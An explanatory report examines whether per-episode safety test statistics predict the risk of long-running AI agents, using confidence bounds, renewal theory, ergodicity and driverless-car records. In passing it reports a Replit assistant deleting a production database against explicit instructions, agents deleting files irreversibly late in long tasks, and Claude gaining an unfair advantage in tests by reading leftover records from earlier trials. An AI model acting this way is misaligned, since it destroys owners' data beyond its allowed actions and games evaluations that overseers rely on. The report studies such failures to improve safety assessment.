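# Do per-episode safety statistics predict the risk of long-running autonomous agents?

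## What do per-episode safety statistics measure, and what makes an agent long-running?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act. The model reads its instructions, chooses a tool such as a command line or a web browser, looks at the result and chooses again. Developers test agents before release by giving them prepared tasks and counting how often something goes wrong. Most of these tests are episodes, which start from a set state, last minutes or hours, and end with a reset that erases whatever the agent did. The per-episode failure rate is the share of episodes in which a defined safety failure occurred. Companies also leave agents running for weeks or months without a reset, and it is not obvious how well the per-episode rate predicts the risk over such a period.

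A hypothetical operations agent watches a company's servers, responds to alerts, restarts services, changes settings and deletes unneeded data. Its developer tests it in 10,000 one-hour episodes, with a full reset after each, and no serious failure occurs. The company then runs the agent on its real servers for a year, or 8,760 hours. The total testing time is longer than the year of deployment. Does that make a serious failure during the year unlikely?

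### How testers arrive at a failure rate

Per-episode safety statistics are computed from a sample of tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it, which this report calls an episode. It advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. For the operations agent, these might include a full disk, an expired security certificate and a faulty software release. A situation that nobody thought to include has no effect on the rate.

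Testers reset the environment after each episode for a good statistical reason: they want each episode to be a separate piece of evidence. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every trial, because leftover files or exhausted memory can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftovers can also make the agent look better than it is. In some internal tests, Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier trials.

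Per-episode safety statistics depend on the rule used to score each episode. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, partly on simulated airline customer service. In those tasks, the agent had to refuse unauthorized changes, get the amounts of money right, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get around policy. Another language model checked the full record of each episode for violations, and the researchers acknowledge that such a judge has reliability problems too. The statistics count behaviour as safe if the harm it causes falls outside the rule, escapes the judge, or appears only after the episode ends. For example, if the operations agent changes a logging setting so that a disk will fill up in three weeks, a one-hour test ends well before anyone could notice.

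The count itself is simple. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) writes it as

violation rate = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N,

where N is the number of episodes and, for a yes-or-no verdict, q is 1 for an episode with a violation and 0 for one without. The operations agent has 10,000 zeros, so its observed rate is zero.

An observed rate is an estimate and should be reported with an interval. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating these intervals, notes that evaluators have largely left them out. The intervals are also easy to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each, which makes 130 episodes per model. If 4 of the 130 contained a violation, the rate would be 3.1%. Treating all 130 as independent draws gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 1.5 percentage points. But if all 4 violations came from the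 same task, the standard error calculated from the 26 task averages would be 3.1 points, twice as large, because repeating a task five times does not supply five new situations. Clustered standard errors account for this repetition, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked them out for language-model tests.

When there are no failures in a test, the observed failure rate p is zero, so the usual formula for the standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/N, also gives exactly zero. This wrongly implies certainty that the agent never fails. A better method is to calculate the highest true failure rate at which 10,000 episodes without a failure would not be very surprising. That upper limit is small but above zero. Using it to estimate risk over a year requires assumptions about how the hours in that year relate to the hours tested.

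Miller treats the test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards institute, makes a related distinction between performance on a benchmark's fixed items and performance on the wider universe of similar items. The second has the wider interval because it includes the chance variation in which items the testers picked. Ten thousand episodes made up of 50 attempts at each of 200 prepared outages would cover only 200 situations. If each of the operations agent's episodes is instead a separately drawn situation, which is the more favourable case, its failure rate estimates the chance of failure in one new episode drawn from the test's task mix.

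That quantity is worth knowing, but it is narrower than a claim about reliability in the engineering sense. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires such a claim to include a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. It also ties the claim to a stated period, which for the operations agent's rate is one hour.

### Three properties of a long-running agent

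*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares most agent evaluations to exams, with a discrete task, a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours, whereas the systems it considers operate for weeks to months. But an agent that worked for a year on 8,760 unconnected jobs, with a complete reset after each, would still face conditions close to those of its test, so length alone doesn't make the difference. Three properties distinguish a long-running agent from this one.

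A long-running agent acts without a full reset, meaning that nothing returns it to the same starting state between tasks. In this report, a run is one continuous period of operation by one agent with no full reset. The agent can be idle for part of a run. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time, wake when an event arrives, do some work, save information about what happened, and go back to sleep, indefinitely. Anthropic calls each waking stretch a "run", but this report counts the whole series as one run because nothing wipes the agent's state in between. A restart doesn't end a run either. In Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents*, an agent's stored data and schedules survive a restart, and only what it held in temporary memory is lost.

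A long-running agent carries over state, including its context (the text the model currently has in view), saved notes, files, permissions, and the changes it has made in the outside world. Suppose the operations agent obtains administrator rights for a repair in hour 300 and never gives them up. It will start every later hour with those rights, which it didn't have at the start of any test episode. Carried-over state can also help. For example, an agent that has learned where a company's servers tend to break may do less damage in its sixth month than in its first.

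Some of the losses an agent causes are irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database against explicit instructions. Whether such a deletion is irreversible depends on the backups. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, reports 65 unsafe actions in the records it audited and classes 75% of them as irreversible. Many came late in a long task, when the agent's context was filling up and it deleted files or freed resources to keep going. These figures count only unsafe actions, so they don't give a rate, but they show the kind of event at issue. In a test, the reset undoes even these losses, so if the operations agent destroys a database in episode 4,000, the database is back for episode 4,001.

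Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, distinguishes execution that lasts hours or days from an identity and memory that outlive any single task. An agent can have one without the other, though Osmani adds that in practice the two blur together.

Products with all three properties were on general sale by late 2026. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers an operations agent that starts investigating when an alert arrives, at any hour, and learns skills from how a customer's team resolves incidents. The customer cases that AWS describes are mostly investigations into what went wrong, whereas the agent in the running example also has the authority to make the repair. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that agents of this type are changing how companies direct their response to outages. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*,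 describes consumer agents that each have their own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps, and keep their context across channels. Meta had released a similar agent three weeks earlier. OpenAI's agents have read-only access to the owner's apps while they look for work that nobody has assigned. Actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic check, and a monitoring system can pause or stop an agent. These controls are meant to limit the most harmful mistakes, but they do not return the agent to a clean state.

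### Four meanings of "risk"

The risk of leaving the operations agent on for a year could mean any of four quantities. T denotes the length of the run.

- The chance of at least one failure by time T.
- The expected number of failures by time T, which is the average count over many imagined repetitions of the same run.
- The expected total loss by time T, which weights each failure by what it costs.
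- The chance of ruin by time T, where ruin is a loss that ends the run or exhausts what its bearer can afford to lose.

The risk that per-episode safety statistics suggest can differ greatly from an agent's long-run risk. Suppose a company can absorb losses of up to $1 million and is choosing among three agents for a year. Agent A makes one $1,000 error every month. Agent B has a 1% chance of making a single $1.2 million error and otherwise makes none. Agent C has a 1% chance of saving a wrong instruction in its memory on the first day. If it does, it makes the same $1,000 error 1,200 times before anyone catches it. Otherwise, it makes no errors.

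| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 12 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Expected total loss | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Chance of ruin | 0% | 1% | 1% |

A buyer who looked only at expected loss would have no preference among the three. A buyer who counted failures would group A with C, even though A is a predictable expense and C can bankrupt the company.

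A per-episode failure rate directly measures the first quantity only when T is a single episode that starts fresh. Multiplying the rate by a number of fresh episodes also gives the expected number that fail. The rate doesn't directly measure the other two quantities, because it counts a misplaced file and a destroyed database as one failure each. Testers can add severity, as Rabanser and colleagues do with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. This helps, but the scale stops at "high", so it can't distinguish a recoverable loss from one that ends the company. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. They also cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which specifies both the severity and the unit of exposure.

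### Hazard rate, absorbing state, independence

The hazard rate is the chance of failure in the next hour, given no failure so far. It can change over time, as it does in human mortality. A 90-year-old is much more likely to die within the year than a 30-year-old, so one average figure for both would be wrong for each. For the operations agent, all 10,000 test episodes are observations of the first hour after a reset, and none covers hour 5,000. Longer tests do not solve this if the analyst pools the hours. *AI Agent Systems* also gives a formula for human interventions per step, which divides all interventions by all steps. Fifty interventions in 50,000 steps give a rate of one per thousand, even if all fifty occurred in the last 5,000 steps, where the rate was one per hundred.

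An absorbing state is one that a process cannot leave once it has entered it. Ruin is an absorbing state by definition, and a chess game is in one after checkmate. If the operations agent deletes the only copy of the customer records, they stay lost however well the agent behaves afterward.

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Rain today and rain tomorrow are not independent, because wet weather tends to last. Resets are meant to make episodes independent, but no resets separate the hours of a long run. In *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents followed replayed news and markets over simulated weeks. Some repeatedly slept too long or forgot their instructions. Such a habit affected many decisions in the same run, so runs of the same model under the same set-up could end with very different results. Persistence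 of this kind is one reason the average over many agents can differ from the average over a single agent's history, a question mathematicians study under the name ergodicity. If an agent either has such a habit from the start or never acquires it, an observer may learn less about the next agent from a hundred decisions in one run than from one decision in each of a hundred runs.

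## When does a per-episode failure rate carry over to a long run, and how much testing does that take?

A per-episode failure rate carries over most simply to an agent with no persistent habits, for which every hour of a run is like a fresh test. Suppose that the operations agent's hours are independent and identically distributed, so that each has the same chance p of a failure. The agent gets through one hour without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through N hours with probability (1 − p)^N. So

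chance of at least one failure in N hours = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in a year of 8,760 hours is 58%. The chance falls to 8% if p is 1 in 100,000, and to just under 0.9% if p is 1 in a million.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the same formula for software that controls machines such as aircraft, counting inputs to the program instead of hours. They note that the formula requires p to stay constant. If p changed during a mission, as an agent's failure rate may during a run, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, each time starting the system in a state it could have reached by then.

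### Runs that start afresh from time to time

The hours of an agent that keeps notes aren't independent, but a weaker condition is enough for many purposes. A regeneration is a moment at which a process starts afresh, independent of its past, and a cycle runs from one regeneration to the next. Suppose the company rebuilds the operations agent from a clean copy whenever its notes grow too long, and also undoes the lasting effects of its work on the servers. Companies can schedule such resets as a safety measure. Each reset starts a new cycle. Within a cycle, hour 40 may depend on hour 3 in any way, as long as the cycles are independent of one another and follow the same probabilities.

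The renewal-reward theorem gives the average loss over a long chain of cycles. Let L be the length of a cycle in hours and C the total loss in that cycle. Both are random, and they may depend on each other. If both have finite averages, then as time goes on

total loss so far / hours so far → E[C] / E[L],

where E means the expected value. In words, the long-run loss per hour equals the expected loss per cycle divided by the expected length of a cycle. The proof is short. After n complete cycles, the total loss is a sum of n values of C and the total time is a sum of n values of L. Dividing both sums by n turns them into averages, which approach E[C] and E[L] by the law of large numbers. The unfinished cycle at the end matters less and less as the total time grows.

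The long-run loss per hour is the average loss per cycle divided by the average cycle length. Averaging each cycle's hourly loss can give a different answer. Suppose half of the cycles last 10 hours and cost nothing, while the other half last 190 hours and cost $1,900 each. The average cycle lasts 100 hours and costs $950, so the long-run loss is $9.50 per hour. Averaging the hourly losses ($0 and $10) gives $5, because it weights short and long cycles equally even though the agent spends 95% of its time in the long ones.

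The compounding formula works for cycles too. If q is the chance that a complete cycle contains a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n cycles is 1 − (1 − q)^n. To estimate q, testers have to run the agent from one regeneration to the next, because one-hour episodes cover only the first hour of a 100-hour cycle.

A failure rate from tests therefore carries over to a long run if four things hold:

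- Each cycle begins in the state in which the test episodes began. If the test servers are a copy made in January and the real ones have since had six months of upgrades, it doesn't.
- The agent meets the same mix of tasks. Suppose it fails in 1% of database migrations and in 0.001% of other jobs. If migrations make up 1% of the test and 10% of the real work, the real failure rate is about nine times the tested one.
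- The reset is real. It has to remove everything that could affect later behaviour, including changes outside the agent's own computer. Restoring a disk doesn't take back an email to a customer.
- No shared cause links the episodes. A faulty model update or a change to a service that the agent relies on can affect many cycles, or many copies of the agent, together.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures share a cause. If 1,000 copies of the operations agent each fail independently at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, about 584 of them will fail at least once in a year. Suppose instead that the next model update has a 1% chance of giving every copy a flaw that causes a failure in one hour out of a hundred, and that otherwise no copy ever fails. The expected rate is still 1 in 10,000 per hour, but there is a 99% chance that no copy fails and a 1% chance that nearly every copy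 fails within three weeks. Ten thousand hours of testing would almost certainly reveal the flaw if the tested version had it, but tests of the current version are no evidence about an update that doesn't exist yet.

### What 10,000 hours without a failure can show

Suppose all four conditions hold and the operations agent's hours are independent. The developer can then calculate the upper limit that 10,000 failure-free test hours put on p. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

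(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03% per hour.

After a test with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes. For 10,000 hour-long episodes, that limit is 0.03% per episode, which compounds to a 93% chance of at least one failure in a year. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, since an agent with no flaws would produce the same record. But the test can't rule out a very high yearly risk. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure, and would then have a 58% chance of failing during the year.

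The calculation also works in reverse. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is at most 1%, the developer needs about 298 agent-years without a failure, because 0.99^298 is about 0.05.

| Yearly risk to rule out | Failure-free testing needed | Time with 1,000 copies in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| above 50% | 4.3 agent-years (38,000 hours) | 1.6 days |
| above 10% | 28 agent-years (249,000 hours) | 10 days |
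| above 1% | 298 agent-years (2.6 million hours) | 109 days |
| above 0.1% | 2,994 agent-years (26 million hours) | 3 years |

These figures assume that no failure occurs during the test. A single failure raises the third row from 298 to about 472 agent-years. The last column also assumes that an hour from each of 1,000 copies is as informative as 1,000 hours from separately drawn situations. A shared cause of failure undermines this assumption the most.

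If the agent regenerates every 100 hours, the developer needs roughly the same total testing time but has to divide the 10,000 hours into 100 complete cycles. If no failures occur, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3% per cycle. Compounding that over the roughly 88 cycles in a year again gives an upper bound of 93%.

### Reliability beyond the reach of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

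They then asked whether steady progress in debugging could replace testing. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one bug was removed to 0.0008 after six were removed. If that trend continued, reaching the required reliability would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli recount that when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, coincident failures were much more frequent than if the versions had failed independently. A test of practical length also can't establish independence when the failures are rare enough.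 If coincident failures happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably contain none. The same caution applies when a company has a second AI model check the operations agent's actions. The company can multiply the two failure rates only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's, and two models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also concluded that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limits of the field. The difficulty is usually in demonstrating that a system meets them. For cars, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that demonstrating safety through test-driving would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. American drivers have roughly one fatal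 accident per 100 million miles. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

A 1% yearly risk limit is much less strict than the limits for aircraft, and software agents are easier to copy than cars. For a large developer, 2.6 million simulated hours may be expensive but possible. I think it is usually harder to make those hours similar enough to real operation for the results to apply.

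### Failures per demand and failures per hour

The operations agent's failure rate is per hour only because its developer chose one-hour tests. In IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, the unit depends on how often a system has to act. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant may sit idle for years, but it has to close when something goes wrong. For systems that have to act no more than once a year, the standard therefore limits the probability of failure per demand. An electronic steering system is in use all the time and could cause an accident at any moment, so the standard limits its dangerous failures per hour. At the strictest of the standard's four levels, the limits are 1 failure in 10,000 demands and 1 dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

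The standard's statistical guidance follows the same division. According to the blog post *Against Software Reliability?*, it models low-demand software as a series of Bernoulli trials, which are independent and share a fixed probability of failure, and high-demand or continuous software as a homogeneous Poisson process, in which failures arrive independently at a constant rate. Both models are versions of the favourable case. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 million hours takes about 300 million failure-free hours, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard describes such levels as very difficult to demonstrate in this way.

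The choice of unit can greatly change how long testing takes. Suppose the operations agent can do serious harm only when someone asks it to delete data, which happens once a week. To keep the yearly risk to 1%, the failure probability per request can then be at most about 1 in 5,200. Testing for this takes about 15,500 simulated requests without a failure. At a minute each, these would take 258 hours instead of 2.6 million. Butler and Finelli found the same effect. For their one-in-a-billion requirement, with tests that take a tenth of a second, the expected test time is over a million years for a system with ten inputs per second and 16 days for one with one input per month.

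This saving requires that harm occur only when the agent responds to a demand, and that each demand be drawn independently from the same distribution as the tests. An agent that looks for work between alerts has no fixed number of demands. It might decide to tidy up old files, for example, and a mistake might create more emergencies. For such an agent, a rate per hour is the safer unit, provided the hours include those when nobody asked it for anything.

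### Getting by with less testing

A developer usually knows something about a system before testing it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list made this point against Kalra and Paddock, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence in its safety. The useful question is therefore how much more confidence test driving adds.

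Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate this. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more than an expert can honestly supply. The conservative version needs only a few such judgments and assumes the worst case consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) applies this kind of reasoning to an expert's claim about a system. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 1.1%, with 1 percentage point of that coming from the expert's doubt.

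For the operations agent, suppose that a review of its permissions and design makes the developer 90% sure that it can't cause a serious failure at all. The remaining 10% is assigned to the failure rate that gives the highest chance of failure in the coming year after a clean test. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a failure during the year is then at most 2.4%. If the developer was only 50% sure beforehand, the limit is about 16%. The result depends heavily on this prior confidence, as the mailing-list contributor concedes, adding that strong claims remain hard to prove. The method allows for uncertainty about the failure rate, but it still assumes that the hours are independent once that rate is fixed.

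Another approach is to look for failures where they are most likely. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) starts from the rule that ordinary testing needs at least 1/ε episodes to give confidence that a failure rate is below ε. One of the agents it tested, which kept a simulated human body standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a program to learn what the dangerous starting positions have in common. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a predictor on the failures of earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, and used it to choose test situations. In the median case, this method found a failure of the standing agent in 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing, and a failure of an agent that drove a simulated car in 198 times fewer.

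A search like this finds failures but distorts the failure rate, because it picks dangerous situations more often than they naturally occur. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each result by how often its situation naturally occurs relative to how often the search picks it. If the search picks a situation 100 times as often as it naturally occurs, a failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate as long as the search has some chance of picking every situation in which the agent can fail.

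Uesato and colleagues tested much simpler systems than today's language-model agents, but the same assumptions would apply to these agents. Testers must know how often each starting situation occurs, and the outcomes of separate episodes must be independent. The saving in testing also depends on earlier versions failing in ways similar to the final one. A search over starting situations will miss a failure that arises only after an agent has accumulated weeks of notes, unless the testers include such notes in those situations.

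In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from tests in which nothing went wrong. Even if a model's answer to a query doesn't show the unwanted behaviour, the query has an underlying probability of producing it, which may be very small. They measure this probability for every test query, take the ten highest values, and extend their trend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

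Suppose that the top 1% of test queries have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and that the top 0.1% have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Between these two thresholds, the negative logarithm of the probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The extrapolation assumes that it keeps falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The threshold for the top 0.01% is then about 1 in 460, and for the top 0.001% about 1 in 60. A deployment with 100,000 queries would include, on average, about one query with at least a 1-in-60 chance of producing a dangerous answer, even though a test with 1,000 queries would probably have produced no dangerous answers.

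The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their tests of worst-query risk, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

The method multiplies together each query's chance of going well and subtracts the result from 1 to get the chance of at least one bad answer. This is the compounding formula with a different p for each query. It assumes that the answers are independent given the queries, and that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Both assumptions are reasonable for many unconnected conversations. But in one long run, the agent's earlier actions help determine what it faces next, so the worst situation it faces in a year may come from a distribution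 that the test never sampled.

### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis come close to the favourable case, because little probably carries over from one trip to the next and a large fleet makes many trips. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 15% if the crashes are independent. The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it is too short for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

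Even in this favourable case, the rate depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate than for human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's newer figures for Austin show far fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, but they cover a different kind of crash and a different period.

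Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven too few miles on freeways. The cars had been on California's freeways for years before the company offered public rides there in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway trips after its cars had trouble in construction zones. It then recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because the software could let a car "enter a closed freeway construction zone", according to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo resumed freeway trips in July with updated software (Technopolis News, 2026, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*).

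The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars drove into the same construction closure near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company stopped freeway trips in its other markets too (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). There were no injuries or collisions. The new recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

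The freeway incidents don't contradict the figures for surface streets, where Waymo's cars kept running, but those figures could not have predicted the freeway pause. They excluded freeways, and they would not have counted these incidents anyway because no one was injured. The incidents also weren't independent. When three cars with the same software enter the same closure, all three incidents come from the same weakness, and the remedy takes every car off the freeway at once.

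More miles with the same software would give a better estimate of how often that weakness leads to an incident, but little information about how often a new release introduces another weakness. The sample size for that second estimate is the number of releases. Most of Waymo's research on its safety record pools the miles from all releases, because separating them by release would reduce statistical power.

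## Why can the average over many agents differ from what happens to one agent?

Waymo's injury rate is an average over thousands of cars. A company that runs one operations agent for a year gets a single history, which an average over many agents may describe badly. If 1,000 companies each ran a copy of the agent for a year, we could record their losses in a table with a row for each copy and a column for each hour. The ensemble average is the average down a column, over all the copies in one hour. The time average is the average along a row, over one copy's hours, as the number of hours grows large. Hourly loss is ergodic if the two averages are equal.

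Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of losing $100 in every hour, independently of everything else. Then every column and every row averages about $1. Now suppose instead that 1% of the copies save a wrong instruction at the start and lose $100 every hour, while the rest never lose anything. The columns still average about $1, but roughly ten rows average $100 and the others average zero, so no company's average hourly loss is close to $1. A developer with 10,000 one-hour test episodes couldn't tell the two situations apart, because about 100 episodes would contain a $100 loss in both.

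### When the two averages agree

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, define ergodicity for agents that receive a numerical reward at each step. A loss counts as a negative reward. Write r(i, t) for the reward of copy i at step t. The rewards are ergodic in the strong sense if, for every step t and every copy i, the ensemble average

[r(1, t) + r(2, t) + … + r(N, t)] / N

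and the time average

[r(i, 1) + r(i, 2) + … + r(i, T)] / T

approach the same number, with probability one, as N and T grow without limit. Asymptotic ergodicity is weaker. It requires the time average to match only the ensemble average late in the run, as t grows large too.

Baumann and colleagues prove a theorem for each definition. Both theorems concern Markov chains, processes that move among states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose the operations agent's notes are either in order or cluttered with outdated entries. Each hour, orderly notes have a 1% chance of becoming cluttered, and the agent has a 9% chance of cleaning up cluttered notes. The agent loses $50 in every hour with cluttered notes and nothing otherwise. In the long run its notes are cluttered 10% of the time, because 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so its time average is a loss of $5 an hour.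 The split of 90% orderly and 10% cluttered is the chain's stationary distribution, which means that if a large group of copies has this split in one hour, it will have it in the next hour too.

For strong ergodicity, the theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it doesn't follow a fixed cycle (such as having cluttered notes exactly every second hour), and that its starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution. This starting distribution makes the expected reward the same at every step, so the ensemble average at each step approaches that value as the number of agents grows. A version of the law of large numbers for Markov chains implies that the time average approaches the same value as the run gets longer.

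Test episodes instead start from a reset that gives every copy orderly notes, so the ensemble average loss in the first hour is zero. After t hours it is $5 × (1 − 0.9^t) per hour, which comes to $3.26 after 10 hours and $4.97 after 50. Ten thousand one-hour episodes would therefore show no losses from an agent that costs its owner about $43,800 a year. A larger sample would not help, because every episode covers only the first hour, which is the least like the rest of the run.

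The theorem for asymptotic ergodicity allows any starting state. It requires that there be no fixed cycles and only one recurrent class, which is a set of states that the agent eventually enters, never leaves, and keeps revisiting. In the example, the influence of the clean start shrinks by a tenth every hour, so running the agent for a few days would be enough to observe the long-run loss.

Both theorems assume a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a constant reward is ergodic whatever the agent does. For a real operations agent, the state would have to include its notes, its permissions and the condition of the company's servers, which nobody can list in full, so the theorems are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for calculating a long-run loss.

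### A delivery robot that can be lost

Baumann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns 100 points for a delivery, minus 1 point for each time step on the way. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80.

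The chance that the robot survives 100 direct trips is 0.99^100, or 37%, so it has a 63% chance of destruction within 100 trips. A destroyed robot earns nothing more. The expected total from n direct trips is therefore not 89.1 × n but

8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n),

which can never exceed 8,910 points. The direct route has the higher expected total for up to 22 trips, and the safe route is ahead from the 23rd. Over 100 trips the expected totals are about 5,650 and 8,000. If the robot uses the time it saves to make more deliveries, the direct route keeps its lead for longer, but it still falls behind after about 1,900 time steps.

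A tester who ran each trip as an episode, with a new robot after every loss, would recommend the direct route. The tester's estimate of 89.1 points would be correct for a first trip. The operations agent could face a similar choice between repairing a database immediately and backing it up first. If skipping the backup saves ten minutes and almost always works, skipping it will look better in an average over separate repairs.

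The robot on the direct route technically satisfies the theorem for asymptotic ergodicity. Its only recurrent class is the destroyed state, which every robot eventually enters, so the ensemble average and the time average both approach zero points. Ergodicity in this sense means only that the two averages approach the same value, which doesn't guarantee safety.

### The coin toss and the Kelly criterion

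The averages can diverge without anything as abrupt as destruction. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) describes a game in which a player's wealth rises by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round. Farmer's *The Peters Paradox* lists the possible results of two rounds for a player who starts with $100: $225 with probability 25%, $90 with probability 50%, and $36 with probability 25%. The mean is $110.25, but a player has a 75% chance of losing money.

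One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long game heads and tails come up about equally often, so a typical player loses about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds the mean is about $13,150, but the median is 52 cents and only 14% of players are ahead. The mean is so much higher than the median because the luckiest 2% of players hold about 99% of all the money.

A player can do better by staking only part of their wealth. With a share f at stake in each round, a head and a tail together multiply wealth by

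(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f².

The growth factor over one win and one loss is largest when the fraction staked, f, is 0.25. It then equals 1.0125, or growth of about 0.6% per round. The factor returns to 1 at f = 0.5, and staking more than half leads to decline.

| Share staked | Typical growth per round | Median after 100 rounds | Mean after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.6% | $186 | $346 |
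| 50% | 0% | $100 | $1,181 |
| 75% | −1.9% | $15 | $3,970 |
| 100% | −5.1% | $0.52 | $13,150 |

Raising the stake always raises the mean, even when it impoverishes nearly every agent. This can also lead standard training methods to poor strategies. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned a strategy that was less damaging than staking everything but still lost money over time.

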